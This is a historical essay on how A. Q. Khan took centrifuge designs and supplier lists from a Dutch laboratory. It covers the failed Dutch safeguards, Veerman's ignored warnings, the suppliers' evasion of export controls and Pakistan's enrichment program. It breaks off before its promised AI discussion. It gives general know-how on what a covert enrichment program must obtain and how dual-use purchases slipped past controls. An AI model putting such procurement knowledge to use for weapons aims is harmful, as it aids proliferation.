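# The A. Q. Khan network: how one insider's knowledge spread secret nuclear programs, and what it suggests about AI

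## What a secret enrichment program needs

Abdul Qadeer Khan (1936–2021) was a Pakistani metallurgist who left a Dutch centrifuge laboratory in 1975 with copied designs. He used them to build Pakistan's uranium enrichment program and later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The laboratory, FDO, worked under contract for Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium that enriches uranium for nuclear power stations. Khan was an insider at FDO, meaning his job gave him legitimate access to some of its secrets. *The A. Q. Khan network* (Breivik and Toft, 2007) assumes that he also took assembly instructions and a list of about a hundred suppliers.

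The business ran until October 2003, when the United States and its allies seized centrifuge parts on a ship bound for Libya. Four months later Khan confessed on Pakistani television. Nearly three decades had passed since the theft, and what one employee carried out of a laboratory had reached four states, counting Pakistan itself. (North Korea denies having bought enrichment technology.)

### Why the uranium is the hard part

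A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Producing this material is the hardest step in building a weapon, according to *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008). The two routes are making plutonium in a reactor and enriching uranium in a plant.

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in weight. About 99.3% of it is uranium-238 and only 0.7% is uranium-235, the isotope a bomb needs. Ordinary chemical methods are little help in separating the two, because they react almost identically. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235 by using a small difference between the isotopes, such as the difference of just over 1% in their weight. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3 to 4% uranium-235. Highly enriched uranium (HEU) starts at 20%, and weapons typically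 use about 90%.

Turning reactor fuel into bomb material takes less work than those percentages suggest. In natural uranium, about 7 of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. To reach 4%, a plant has to remove about 825 of the other 993. To reach 90%, it has to remove only about 167 more. Real plants lose some uranium-235 in the process, but most of the sorting is still done by the time the uranium is fit for a reactor. A plant large enough to fuel one commercial reactor could therefore, by the estimate of Wood and colleagues, make HEU for dozens of weapons a year, and its operators could begin the switch within days. Because the same centrifuges can make reactor fuel, a government that builds them can truthfully point to a peaceful use.

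A gas centrifuge is a hollow tube that spins at very high speed. Operators feed it uranium hexafluoride, a compound of uranium and fluorine that turns to gas when warmed. The spin presses the heavier molecules towards the wall a little more strongly than the lighter ones, and two streams leave the machine, one slightly richer in uranium-235 than the gas that went in and one slightly poorer. Because a single machine enriches the gas only slightly, engineers pipe many together in a cascade, in which each stage passes its richer gas on to the next. They can add stages to raise the level of enrichment, or add machines to each stage to produce more enriched uranium.

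Earlier enrichment plants were easy to detect. The main method after the Second World War was gaseous diffusion, which uses hundreds or thousands of large compressors to force the gas through porous barriers. For the same floor area, a diffusion plant draws about sixty times as much power as a centrifuge plant, whose consumption Wood and colleagues compare to that of an average food services building. A centrifuge hall gives off too little heat to stand out in infrared images, and from outside it can look like any other industrial building. Air sampling works only within a few kilometres because so little gas escapes, so it helps only people who already know where to look.

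R. Scott Kemp, one of the three scientists behind that comparison, went further in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), arguing that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s, even without foreign help. An early enrichment plant used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s, Kemp wrote, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could have built a centrifuge plant that produced enough uranium for one bomb a year, fit in a high-school cafeteria and ran on one diesel generator. But this describes a working plant, and several well-funded programs spent years failing to build one.

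### What a program has to obtain

A government that wants to enrich uranium in secret has to bring together:

- centrifuge designs, with drawings and manufacturing instructions for the parts;
- the parts, or the metals and machine tools for making them;
- suppliers who will sell these things without asking much about their use;
- uranium hexafluoride, which requires a source of uranium and a chemical plant to convert it;
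- engineers and technicians who can assemble the machines, run them and repair them;
- money, usually over many years;
- political protection, at home and against foreign governments that might cut off aid or demand inspections.

Khan's papers gave Pakistan the designs and a list of suppliers. A design is easy to copy once somebody has it. Albright and Hinderstein (2005), in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks*, considered the network's library of designs and manufacturing manuals the key to its success, and feared that surviving copies could form the core of another network. The supplier list is easier to underrate, but it spared Pakistan much of the search for firms that could already make a given part to the required standard.

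Money was perhaps the smallest obstacle for a state that wanted only a small plant, which Kemp estimated in 2014 could cost as little as $20 million. Protection mattered much more. Pakistani governments denied for almost two decades that their scientists took part in illicit purchases, and blocked investigations at home. Albright and Hinderstein also blame the United States for too often putting other priorities ahead of stopping Khan in the 1980s and 1990s.

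Trained people are the hardest requirement to judge, because part of what they know is never written down. This tacit knowledge is skill gained through practice that drawings and manuals do not fully convey, such as knowing how a well-balanced machine sounds or which assembly step a newcomer will get wrong. Documents can be copied quickly, but a new team must learn tacit knowledge from people who already have it or by trial and error.

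Knowledge of how to build a reliable centrifuge first came to the West in the memory of Gernot Zippe, an Austrian physicist. The Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb program, favoured centrifuges early on and gave all the work on them to one laboratory at the University of Virginia, but gave up on them in 1944. In the early 1950s, Zippe and his colleagues got a centrifuge to run reliably while he was in Soviet captivity. The Soviet Union released him in 1956, and in 1958 and 1959 he showed the Virginia laboratory how to do it. In *Zippe's Centrifuges*, the historian Wellerstein (2012) stresses that the improved machine contained no special material and no real secret, only a few clever engineering changes. The United States tried to restrict the technology again in 1960, but by then scientists in Europe were free to develop it without American permission.

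Iraq had a similar experience. It began a covert centrifuge program in 1987 and floundered until several disaffected German engineers came to help. With them it built a modified version of an old Urenco design and tested it shortly before the war of January 1991. Neither case shows the effect of skill without documents, since Zippe's ideas soon appeared in written progress reports and the Iraqis were working from an existing design. Still, Khan's network seems to have expected its customers to struggle with drawings and parts alone, since it offered Libya continuing technical help with assembling and running its plant. Pakistan also ran into problems at its enrichment site at Kahuta "for which a solution could not be bought", as Breivik and Toft put it. Specialists dispute how much weight to give such difficulties.

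### How many machines make a bomb

Khan's network sold the first two centrifuge types that Pakistan had deployed in large numbers, the P-1 and the faster P-2, both derived from European designs. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that the 500 P-1s that went to Iran in the mid-1990s could have produced about a quarter of a bomb's worth of weapons-grade uranium in a year. At that rate, making enough for one bomb a year takes roughly 2,000 P-1s. Libya ordered 10,000 P-2s, enough for about ten bombs a year, or one bomb a year for roughly every 1,000 machines.

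These are rules of thumb for machines that run steadily, and early machines often broke. But they show how far a laboratory success is from an arsenal. The first complete cascade that Iran began testing, in April 2006, had 164 machines of Iran's own version of the P-1. By the same arithmetic, that cascade would have needed about twelve years to produce enough material for one bomb.

The number of parts is more daunting. Each centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components, so Libya's order came to about a million parts, and even a plant of 1,000 machines needs about 100,000. A country that starts without a precision-engineering industry can't make all of these quickly by itself, so it has to buy abroad. Large foreign orders leave traces, which might expose a centrifuge program even if its building is well hidden.

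### Treaty, inspectors and export rules in the 1970s

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* opened for signature in 1968 and took force in 1970. It recognizes five nuclear-weapon states, those that had exploded a device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons. In exchange, they were to receive help with peaceful nuclear technology, and the five were eventually to disarm. Article III requires the other members to accept safeguards, the accounting and inspections by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use.

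Pakistan never signed the treaty, so its weapons program did not violate it, and the IAEA had no right to inspect its centrifuge plants. States outside the treaty could still accept inspection of particular sites, often because a foreign supplier insisted on it, but those agreements covered only what the IAEA called "specified facilities or materials". A country could legally have an inspected reactor in one town and an uninspected enrichment plant in another.

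Iran and Libya were members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea joined in 1985. For them the weak point was the inspections. A member state declared its nuclear material and kept records of it, and IAEA inspectors checked those records against their own measurements. The IAEA's whole safeguards department had 138 people in 1976. In *Control of Proliferation* (1977), the US Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, found that the IAEA had no authority to detect clandestine weapons facilities.

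The agency had not yet applied safeguards to any enrichment plant. Under the procedures then being considered, inspectors would have to stay out of the cascade area and infer what happened inside from what went in and came out. They would be kept out because companies wanted to protect their commercial secrets and governments feared that inspectors would spread enrichment technology. The Office of Technology Assessment was certain that the ban would apply at Urenco's plant at Almelo in the Netherlands, which Khan had visited repeatedly while he worked for FDO.

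It is debatable whether the IAEA lacked the right to look for undeclared material. The model agreement for treaty members refers to safeguards on "all" material in all peaceful nuclear activities. *INFCIRC 153 after 25 years*, a study of how governments negotiated that agreement, treats it as a misconception that safeguards cover only declared material. But former inspectors shared that misconception, stating publicly that they could verify only what a country had declared. In practice, nobody visited a plant that a government did not mention, and Iraq relied on this for years. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) recounts how, after the 1991 war, part of Iraq's covert program was found to have operated close to sites under IAEA inspection.

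In 1974 a group of exporting countries agreed on a "trigger list" of nuclear equipment and materials, so named because exporting any listed item triggered a requirement for IAEA safeguards. The same year India exploded a nuclear device made using Canadian and American technology, and the United States called the main suppliers together to tighten the terms. Their guidelines, which the IAEA published in 1978, required buyers to promise not to use their purchases for explosives and to accept inspection of whatever they bought. Suppliers were to show "restraint" in selling enrichment technology, but they could still sell it. Buyers did not have to open all their other nuclear sites to inspection, because France refused to agree to that condition.

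The export controls also missed most of what Pakistan bought. The trigger list covered items made specially for nuclear use, but Pakistan mostly bought dual-use items, which have ordinary industrial uses as well. British officials called these the "grey area". Controlling them too tightly would hurt honest trade, but accepting every plausible explanation would let some of the goods reach a weapons program. *Finally a functional regime* (Stewart, 2025), a history drawn largely from British archives, shows that Britain knew as early as 1976 that Pakistan might be seeking inverters, a type of electrical equipment common in industry, for an enrichment plant. Officials were still debating whether to control inverter exports in the autumn of 1978. Dutch officials asked two companies not to ship centrifuge parts to Pakistan, but they had no export ban to invoke, and the companies shipped the parts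 anyway.

Britain then had to approach other manufacturing countries one at a time, because the suppliers' group had held its last meeting of the decade in September 1977. Stewart attributes the pause to the deadlock with France and to the Carter administration's new focus on reprocessing, the extraction of plutonium from used reactor fuel. American diplomats also pressed Pakistan and its suppliers mainly over reprocessing, while Pakistan was buying equipment for centrifuges.

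The group did not meet again until March 1991. A year later it adopted controls on dual-use goods, covering 67 categories according to NTI's *Nuclear Suppliers Group*. The discovery of Iraq's program had produced the support for such controls that Britain lacked in the 1970s. By then Pakistan had been enriching uranium for years, and Iran had held its first centrifuge drawings since 1987.

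## Inside the Dutch laboratory, 1972–1975, and the warnings that failed

Khan reached the centrifuge project through an ordinary engineering career. He grew up in Bhopal, in British India, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and went to Europe to study in 1961. He earned a degree in metallurgical engineering at Delft in 1967 and a doctorate at Leuven, in Belgium, in 1972. That May he started work in Amsterdam at FDO, a laboratory owned by the Dutch engineering group Stork. FDO did research for Ultra Centrifuge Nederland (UCN), the Dutch partner in Urenco, and Khan's job was to help strengthen the centrifuges' metal parts.

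### Three and a half years of access

Khan first visited UCN's enrichment plant at Almelo on 8 May 1972, within a week of starting work, according to *A. Q. Khan Nuclear Chronology* (Laufer, 2005). He had no clearance for the plant, but his employers allowed the visit, and he went back many times. Laufer writes that Dutch intelligence began to watch Khan early on because he kept asking for technical information unrelated to his own projects.

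Translating gave Khan access to papers that his work as a metallurgist did not. FDO needed some reports on making centrifuge parts translated into English. Khan offered to have his wife translate them, FDO agreed, and he took the reports home, some of them marked confidential. These details come from a secret government report of July 1979, which a Dutch radio program obtained and described in *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie dan tot nu toe* (VPRO Argos, 2005). Late in 1974 UCN also asked him to translate documents on two German centrifuges, the G-1 and the G-2, into Dutch, and he had them to himself for 16 days.

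By then he had offered his services to Pakistan. In September 1974, four months after India's nuclear test, Khan wrote to the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. He had been at FDO for more than two years and would soon work on the German documents. These dates don't show when he began collecting information for Pakistan, because he was already asking questions outside his own field before he wrote, and he may have asked them to help Pakistan or out of curiosity.

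In August 1975 a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium approached a Dutch company for inverters, and Pakistan began buying from Urenco's suppliers. Witnesses reportedly heard Khan ask suspicious questions at a nuclear trade show in Switzerland. In October he was taken off centrifuge work. Justice minister Piet Hein Donner told the Dutch lower house in January 2006 that a security official at the economics ministry had pressed for this. A limited inquiry found no grounds for going further. Khan stayed at FDO for another two months and left for Pakistan on 15 December. FDO's former lawyer recalled that he had gone on holiday and not come back. He remained an FDO employee on paper until March 1976.

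### What he took

Nobody has an inventory of what Khan took. Laufer lists copied blueprints of centrifuges and other components, along with contact details for nearly 100 suppliers. Dutch ministers have contradicted one another about the blueprints. In 2004 the foreign minister, Ben Bot, wrote to parliament that the centrifuges found in Iran and Libya strengthened the suspicion that Khan had stolen the designs. Less than two years later the economics minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told parliament that Khan had probably taken no blueprints and had mostly reconstructed the machines from what he had learned. Brinkhorst's evidence was that Khan later wrote to the Netherlands asking for details he would not have needed if he had the blueprints.

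That argument is weak, because a man with drawings of some parts may still lack drawings of others. The network later had European-derived drawings to sell, and the simplest explanation is that they came from copies made at FDO and Almelo. But Pakistani engineers could also have redrawn the designs in Pakistan, so the sales alone do not prove what Khan took out of the Netherlands in 1975.

Nobody in the Dutch government disputed that Khan took knowledge of the suppliers. Pakistan was soon buying from them, and the information stayed sensitive for decades. When the government released the annexes of its 1979 investigation, Brinkhorst (2005) explained in *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* that officials had blacked out company names partly because knowing who certain manufacturers were could still help a weapons program. He told MPs the next month that the supplier names and the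 details of key centrifuge parts together formed a sort of "shopping list".

### The secret report and the public one

The Netherlands did not investigate seriously until 1979, after a German television crew reported on the affair. A team working for several ministries completed a secret report in July, and an interdepartmental working group completed what is now known as the Bos report in October. The government gave parliament a public version in early 1980.

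The July text, as VPRO Argos quoted it, concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge at FDO. This probably included the 4-M, a Dutch design still under development when he worked there and the most modern one in 1979. The public version was much milder. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, an online archive on Dutch nuclear power, it said the working group could not establish conclusively that Khan had deliberately taken secret data or passed them to a foreign power. The group did find it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him, and that this had saved "considerable time" in setting up a pilot plant.

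These conclusions are closer than they sound, because the July text describes what Khan had the chance to learn, while the public version describes what investigators could prove he took. The larger difference is that the public version omitted the 4-M and described a shipment of special steel tubes to Pakistan without naming the supplier. A law student in Tilburg found the name, according to an American diplomatic cable held by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington.

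There were good reasons to keep a current centrifuge design and a list of manufacturers out of a public document. But according to VPRO Argos, the government kept saying that Khan had obtained only outdated technology. Bot wrote in 2004 that there was nothing to add to the 1980 report. MPs could not compare the two versions until late 2005, when the government released the Bos working group's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)* (2005) with the names of people and companies blacked out.

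The July text stated only that Khan could have seen the 4-M drawings. VPRO Argos considered this certain, because an annex to the report contains a handwritten table of his assignments. From 1975 the table lists translations of reports under the 4-M, and it also lists metallurgical research he did for that machine. This is good evidence that he handled 4-M documents, but it does not show that he copied the design or that Pakistan built from it.

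Khan's access to 4-M papers is much better documented than their influence on Pakistan's P-1. The evidence for that influence comes from an analysis by the journalist Mark Hibbs in the trade newsletter Nuclear Fuel in January 2005, which the campaign group Stop Wapenhandel summarized in *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005). Hibbs reported that some details of the P-1 resembled the 4-M, and that an unnamed senior official who had worked on both the Iranian and the Libyan investigations saw Dutch rather than German "finger prints" on the technology. A year earlier, however, the IAEA had equated Libya's version of the P-1 with the German G-1, and Laufer still derived the P-1 from the G-1 in September 2005. Stop Wapenhandel itself asked whether somebody other than Khan might have passed on the 4-M.

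### Frits Veerman's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO and a colleague of Khan's, noticed what Khan was doing and tried to report it. He later told investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. He also said he was offered a free ticket to Pakistan more than once. The fullest official account of what happened to him is *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (Ministerie van BZK, 2021), in which lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry examined whether the state had wronged him.

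In 1975 Veerman anonymously telephoned FDO's parent company and told a director's secretary of his suspicions about a foreign colleague. When he saw no sign of action, he called her again, still anonymously. The ministry could not establish whether he mentioned Khan by name. In 1976, while riding in his supervisor's car, he said he was surprised that a foreign colleague could see information that he himself had needed vetting to see. He kept the remark vague because he knew that the supervisor and Khan got on well.

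Once it was clear that Khan would not return, the parent company's directors invited Veerman to a meeting in September 1976, which an officer of the BVD, the Dutch domestic security service, also attended. This time Veerman was specific. The following summer he showed FDO's management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph items that were state secrets. Veerman told the BVD in 1979 that FDO had repeatedly asked him for the letter, and that he had heard it would be dangerous for the company if the police got it and better to burn it. He refused to hand it over, and later gave the BVD his original letters from Khan.

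In October 1977 FDO applied for permission to dismiss Veerman, citing a shortage of work, and he lost his job on 1 July 1978. No public body connected the dismissal to his warnings until 7 July 2020, when the Huis voor Klokkenluiders, the Dutch whistleblowers' authority, recognized him as a whistleblower. It found it plausible that his report had led FDO first to change his duties and then to dismiss him, according to the interior minister's summary for parliament in *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (Tweede Kamer, 2020). The national ombudsman had decided in 1986 that the dismissal did not follow directly from his giving information to the BVD, the security service. The two findings can both be true, because the ombudsman was judging the BVD and the whistleblowers' authority was judging FDO. Veerman died in February 2021, before the ministry finished its review.

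Veerman's account differs from the archives on two points. He estimated that the BVD and the police had questioned him about 30 times, and said that they had searched his home without showing a warrant. The BVD's file contains three interviews, one in 1976 and two in 1979, and a police record from June 1980 gives the number of BVD visits as three or four. Veerman also said that a particular detective had always been present, but the detective told the ministry that he had attended none of the interviews. The detective had, however, said in a documentary that Veerman had suffered an enormous injustice.

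There were probably more interviews than the three on file. According to a note of May 1984, nobody could find a proper report of the September 1976 conversation. The ombudsman's decision also mentions a 1983 meeting between Veerman and the head of the BVD that does not appear in the file. Most of the police records from the places where he lived and worked are gone as well. Even so, the surviving records show nowhere near 30 interviews. Veerman's stories also varied over the years. The ministry points this out by quoting Dirk van Delft's book *Splijtstof*, in which Veerman's son recalls that his father could exaggerate.

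The other disagreement is over when he first warned his superiors. He told the police in 1980 that he had warned them while Khan still worked at FDO, but the 1979 working group dated his warning to September 1976, nine months after Khan had left. The dates may differ partly because of what counts as a warning. The ministry accepts that the anonymous calls took place in 1975, but they went to the parent company, not his superiors. The remark in the car was vague, and the ministry dates it only to 1976. Khan was formally an employee until March of that year.

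Of Veerman's warnings, only the 1975 calls came early enough to stop Khan from leaving with the documents, and the secretary who took the two anonymous calls had little to act on. The September 1976 report came too late for that, though it might still have helped governments interrupt Pakistan's purchases. Van Delft doubts that the Netherlands could have stopped Khan by taking Veerman seriously, but thinks that better intelligence work by the BVD might have stopped him.

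### The conviction, its reversal and the missing file

Dutch prosecutors decided in February 1981 to take Khan to court, but they issued no arrest warrant because Pakistan was not going to extradite him. On 14 November 1983 a court in Amsterdam convicted him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison. According to Stop Wapenhandel, the case rested on two letters in which he had asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components. If so, no court has ruled on what he took with him in 1975.

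Khan appealed. On 28 March 1985 the appeal court declared the summons void because prosecutors had sent it to an address where he was not living, which overturned his conviction. The judges did not rule on whether he was guilty. Prosecutors could have tried again, but they dropped the case, in August 1985 by one official account and in 1986 by others. Donner defended the decision in 2006. He argued that nobody knew exactly where Khan lived, so a second summons might have failed in the same way, and that neither Pakistan nor the other countries Khan visited would have handed him over. FDO also stood trial, and a court acquitted it in November 1984.

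In January 2004, when Khan's sales were in the news, two of the judges who had convicted him asked to see the file again. The court archivist told them that somebody had requested it about ten years earlier and never returned it. In February the archivist wrote that it must have been destroyed on schedule. He died that May, and the public learned of the loss only in September 2005.

The Rijksarchiefinspectie, which inspects Dutch state archives, reported on Khan's missing criminal file in *Rapportage vermissing strafdossier A. Khan bij de rechterlijke macht in Amsterdam* (2005). The card that tracked the file ends in 1985 with a handwritten note that the file had gone back to the prosecutor, and there is no later record of it. The central archive kept no register of individual files, no central record of loans and no list of which files it destroyed. Donner first told parliament that staff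 had destroyed the file under the normal rules. When an MP pressed him, he said this was only probable.

Even the destruction he described would have been a mistake. The Rijksarchiefinspectie concluded that the core of the file should have been kept permanently, but that court archivists commonly misread the rules for such cases, and it had repeatedly found similar failings elsewhere. Carelessness is therefore enough to explain the loss, although nobody can now rule out theft. Any record of Veerman's examination as a witness in February 1983 disappeared with the file. He said that up to 15 men had pressured him at the examination to keep quiet, and no surviving document confirms or refutes this.

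### Did the CIA ask the Dutch to leave him alone?

According to Stop Wapenhandel's summary, the New York Times reported on 26 December 2004 that the CIA had twice kept the Dutch from arresting Khan, once in the late 1970s and once in the 1980s, to monitor Pakistan's program more closely. In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, economics minister when Khan left and prime minister from 1982, spoke on Argos of suspected CIA interference. The following month Laufer's chronology presented the two interventions as fact.

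Donner had read the transcript of the Lubbers interview and told parliament that Lubbers had only raised the possibility. He added that intelligence services did not confide in economics ministers, and that the prosecution was already under way by the time Lubbers became prime minister. But an American request could still have come later, when prosecutors were deciding whether to start again. The interior minister, Johan Remkes, said that the security service knew nothing of a CIA wish to let Khan go. He would not deny that the service had been in contact with foreign services about Khan, and he refused to say whether the CIA was among them. Krista van Velzen, an opposition MP, said she had heard former CIA employees contradict the government, but she did not name them.

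Khan had lived in Pakistan since December 1975, and by Donner's account the Dutch had no firm evidence against him before 1979, so a request in the late 1970s would have had to concern one of his return visits. According to Kernenergie in Nederland, the government let him in at least three times on humanitarian grounds, and the head of the BVD approved at least one of those visits. In December 1988 the Dutch detained and expelled him. Leaving a suspect free in order to follow him is normal for an intelligence service, and a former prime minister's suspicion carries some weight. But the claim rests on that suspicion and on press reports, and Laufer names no witness or document for it. The missing file would probably not have settled the question, since Donner called it the last place where anyone would find traces of a foreign service.

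### Where each safeguard gave way

The rule that should have kept Khan out was already in force when FDO hired him. Under the Treaty of Almelo, which set up the British, Dutch and German collaboration in 1970, citizens of other countries could see confidential information only if a joint committee of the three governments expressly agreed. Norman Lamont, the junior British energy minister, told parliament that the Dutch never asked the committee about Khan (Hansard, 1979). He also said the three governments had recognized from the outset that preventing proliferation required tight control of the information. By contrast, Brinkhorst argued in 2006 that nobody in the early 1970s regarded centrifuges as a proliferation risk.

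Better background checks would probably not have made up for this. The Dutch asked the Belgian security service about Khan and learned nothing, and there may have been nothing to find in 1972. The nationality rule would have put his name before British and German officials even if nothing in his past looked suspicious. They might still have approved him, but they would at least have known he was there.

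Once Khan was inside, little limited him to the information his job required. FDO and UCN treated translation as a chore that any trusted colleague could do, so Khan, a metallurgist, received manufacturing reports and complete German documents. FDO's head of personnel, who was also its security inspector, could list the reports that Khan and his wife had translated, so the company had the information it needed to spot the problem in its own records. It emerged in 1987 that two Czechoslovak trainees might also have had access to all of FDO's secret centrifuge research from 1968 onwards.

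Veerman had nobody safe to tell. His supervisor was on good terms with Khan, and the company stood to suffer if the story came out. When he finally met a security officer, his employers' directors were in the room. Donner said in 2006 that the prosecution service could not have acted on Veerman's information because it never received it. That is a fair defence of the prosecutors, but the information should have reached them. FDO, its parent company and the BVD all had it by September 1976, and none of them passed it to anybody who could open a case.

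The Dutch failure to follow up on their suspicions is the hardest to excuse. In October 1975 officials were worried enough to end Khan's centrifuge work, but they let him remain in the building and did not recover what he had at home. Donner argued that the law required hard evidence of a crime, which he dated to 1979. That explains why the Dutch did not prosecute Khan, but they needed no proof to warn their partners. The treaty obliged them to report apparent breaches of security, yet they did not tell the joint committee that Khan had left for Pakistan, and they told it only long afterwards that he might have taken secrets with him.

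Britain had to ask for a full report in April 1979, after reading about Khan in the press, and Lamont was still waiting for a satisfactory explanation that December. Tam Dalyell, the Labour MP who had forced the debate, argued that if the Dutch had told Britain about Khan as soon as they knew what he had done, British officials might have understood more readily why Pakistan wanted inverters, and might have controlled the exports before late 1978. Stewart's archival history weakens this argument somewhat, since it shows that Britain already suspected the purpose in 1976, but news of Khan would have given officials a stronger reason to act.

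## Pakistan builds its enrichment plant, 1975–1990

Pakistan made its first known attempt to buy centrifuge equipment in August 1975, four months before Khan left the Netherlands. S. A. Butt, a physicist at the Pakistani embassy in Belgium, asked a Dutch company for inverters, which control centrifuge motors. According to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*, a collection of declassified American papers, Butt directed a European purchasing network for Munir Ahmad Khan, the chairman of the Pakistan Atomic Energy Commission, who was not related to A. Q. Khan. The state therefore seems to have had buyers in Europe before A. Q. Khan came home with his list of suppliers. A 2005 thesis by Christopher Clary, as summarized by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), traces A. Q. Khan's later export business to one part of Pakistan's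 own purchasing network.

In 1976 Khan began work on centrifuges under Munir Khan, and they soon clashed. That July the prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, gave A. Q. Khan independent control of enrichment, and he founded Engineering Research Laboratories. Its plant at Kahuta, near Rawalpindi, first enriched uranium in April 1978. General Zia ul-Haq, who had overthrown Bhutto in 1977, renamed the organization Khan Research Laboratories (KRL) in 1981.

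| Step | Date | Time since Khan left FDO |
|---|---|---|
| First known purchasing attempt | August 1975 | 4 months before |
| Khan founds his own laboratory | 31 July 1976 | 7½ months |
| Kahuta first enriches uranium | 4 April 1978 | 2 years 4 months |
| Enough HEU for one weapon | 1983 to mid-1980s | 7 to 10 years |
| Barely one weapon | 1987 | about 11 years |
| A weapon that a fighter jet could deliver | 1995 | about 19 years |

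Laufer dates the HEU to the mid-1980s. The National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010) gives 1983, following the physicist David Albright. The last two dates come from the Archive's *China May Have Helped Pakistan Nuclear Weapons Design, Newly Declassified Intelligence Indicates* (2013).

Khan's laboratory took 20 months to enrich its first uranium and another five to eight years to make enough for a bomb, which required far more machines. American intelligence missed the quick start and then overestimated the later pace, predicting in July 1982 that Pakistan could have five to ten uranium weapons by the end of 1986.

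### Why European firms kept selling

The best-documented sale was of steel tubes. The Dutch government's 1980 public report mentioned the export of 6,500 specially hardened tubes suspected of being centrifuge parts. The supplier was Van Doorne Transmissie in Tilburg. Frank Slijper's *Project Butter Factory* (2007), a study of Khan's Dutch suppliers, found that the company shipped 6,200 tubes to Pakistan between November 1976 and September 1979, when customs officers at Schiphol airport stopped another 300.

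The order had come through the Pakistani embassy in Bonn, according to *The Khan Affair* (1980), a cable from the U.S. Embassy in The Hague to Washington. Van Doorne's manager said that anybody could order these common tubes anywhere, that the company had kept nothing secret, and that it learned it needed a licence only when customs returned the last batch. The economics ministry replied that the company had ignored spoken and written warnings. But a ministry official admitted to American diplomats that steel tubing did not generally need an export licence. The government expected traders to recognize a possible nuclear use and apply for a licence themselves.

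This left much to the seller's conscience. Van Doorne's owners had sold their car and truck businesses, and the transmission business they kept had never succeeded, so they probably welcomed the orders. The ministry had known about the deal from the start, according to Slijper, but took no serious action until September 1979. When the case came to court in 1984, there was evidence that the managers believed the tubes were for centrifuges. The company was still not convicted, because prosecutors could not prove that the tubes had been specially developed for centrifuges. The public prosecutor did not appeal.

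Inverters also had civilian uses. The German firm Team Industries bought them for Pakistan from Emerson Electric's British operation, and the Pakistani embassy said they were for a textile mill. In the German television documentary that exposed Khan in 1979, the Labour MP Frank Allaun said that their frequency matched that of equipment used by Britain's atomic energy authority and did not suit textile mills. Team Industries answered that the sale was legal. The reporter, Ernst Martin, was satisfied that the European firms had not known what their products were for. The evidence from the Van Doorne trial makes it hard to believe that this was generally true.

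Martin also interviewed the managing director of Uranit, the German partner in Urenco, who argued that a country able to build a car could develop a primitive centrifuge, and that buying parts abroad would only save it time. He thought preventing proliferation was a political problem with no technical solution. This view suited his interests as an exporter, but some independent scientists have since argued much the same.

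Henk Slebos's trade with Khan began with their friendship. They had met in the 1960s, when both were studying metallurgy at Delft, and in the mid-1970s Slebos worked for another Urenco subcontractor. He flew to Pakistan in late 1976 and later told a court that he had supplied Khan's project regularly from early 1977. He described the work as solving problems with a fellow metallurgist, which led to business.

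Dutch investigators warned Slebos in 1980, but he went on supplying goods because, he testified, his finances were bad and he expected a fine at worst. In 1983 customs caught him exporting an oscilloscope, an electronic measuring instrument, without a licence, and in 1985 a court sentenced him to a year in prison. The appeal court reduced this to a suspended sentence and a fine of 20,000 guilders. A Swiss company he had set up for sales to Pakistan had made a profit of 450,000 guilders in 1981 alone.

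Even FDO, Khan's former employer, sold to Pakistan. By 1979 it had received orders for vacuum and measuring equipment worth 1.3 million guilders. Its sales manager visited Pakistan three times and said he had consulted the Dutch security service, the BVD, before and after each trip. The service thus had a source inside the trade, which may have made it less eager to stop the trade.

Tighter controls in one country could also send the buyers to another. The Dutch refused Slebos permission to handle a Japanese lathe ordered by a Pakistani fertilizer company, which Dutch officials suspected of buying for the nuclear program. His lawyers told the court that the company later bought two identical machines directly from Japan.

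### What Pakistan added

The theft gave Pakistan tested designs and the names of firms that could make the parts. According to the National Security Archive, the Pakistanis still lacked the designs the Dutch had used to stop centrifuges from vibrating so badly that they crashed, and Khan's team had to solve the problem without them. Pakistani engineers also learned to copy and manufacture inverters. American intelligence had overestimated what Pakistan had in January 1979, when it judged that the country had "probably acquired all the technology" critical to running an enrichment plant, including the expertise.

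Starting in 1987, KRL published technical papers on centrifuges, including information that the United States and European governments would normally have classified. Laufer takes the papers as evidence that the laboratory was competent in many aspects of design and operation. But KRL had more than a decade of practice by then, so the papers are weak evidence of how much Khan's staff understood in 1978.

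Pakistan already had trained scientists and engineers before Khan returned. The physicist Zia Mian notes in his foreword to Slijper's study that more than a hundred Pakistani scientists had studied in the United States under Atoms for Peace, an American program for sharing civilian nuclear technology. One of them was Munir Khan. The army provided engineers for Kahuta, and an officer ran the Special Works Organisation, the purchasing arm of Pakistan's nuclear program.

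It is harder to trace who paid for the program. Martin's documentary claimed that Libya was financing all of it, but its evidence was mostly reports of Libyan offers. CIA analysts thought in July 1979 that Libya and other Islamic countries might be contributing. However much money came from abroad, Pakistani governments kept the program going through a coup, Bhutto's execution and the loss of American aid. Khan, an employee with stolen drawings, could not have supplied that commitment. Bhutto had already decided to seek nuclear weapons in 1972, more than two years before Khan wrote to him.

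### Help from China

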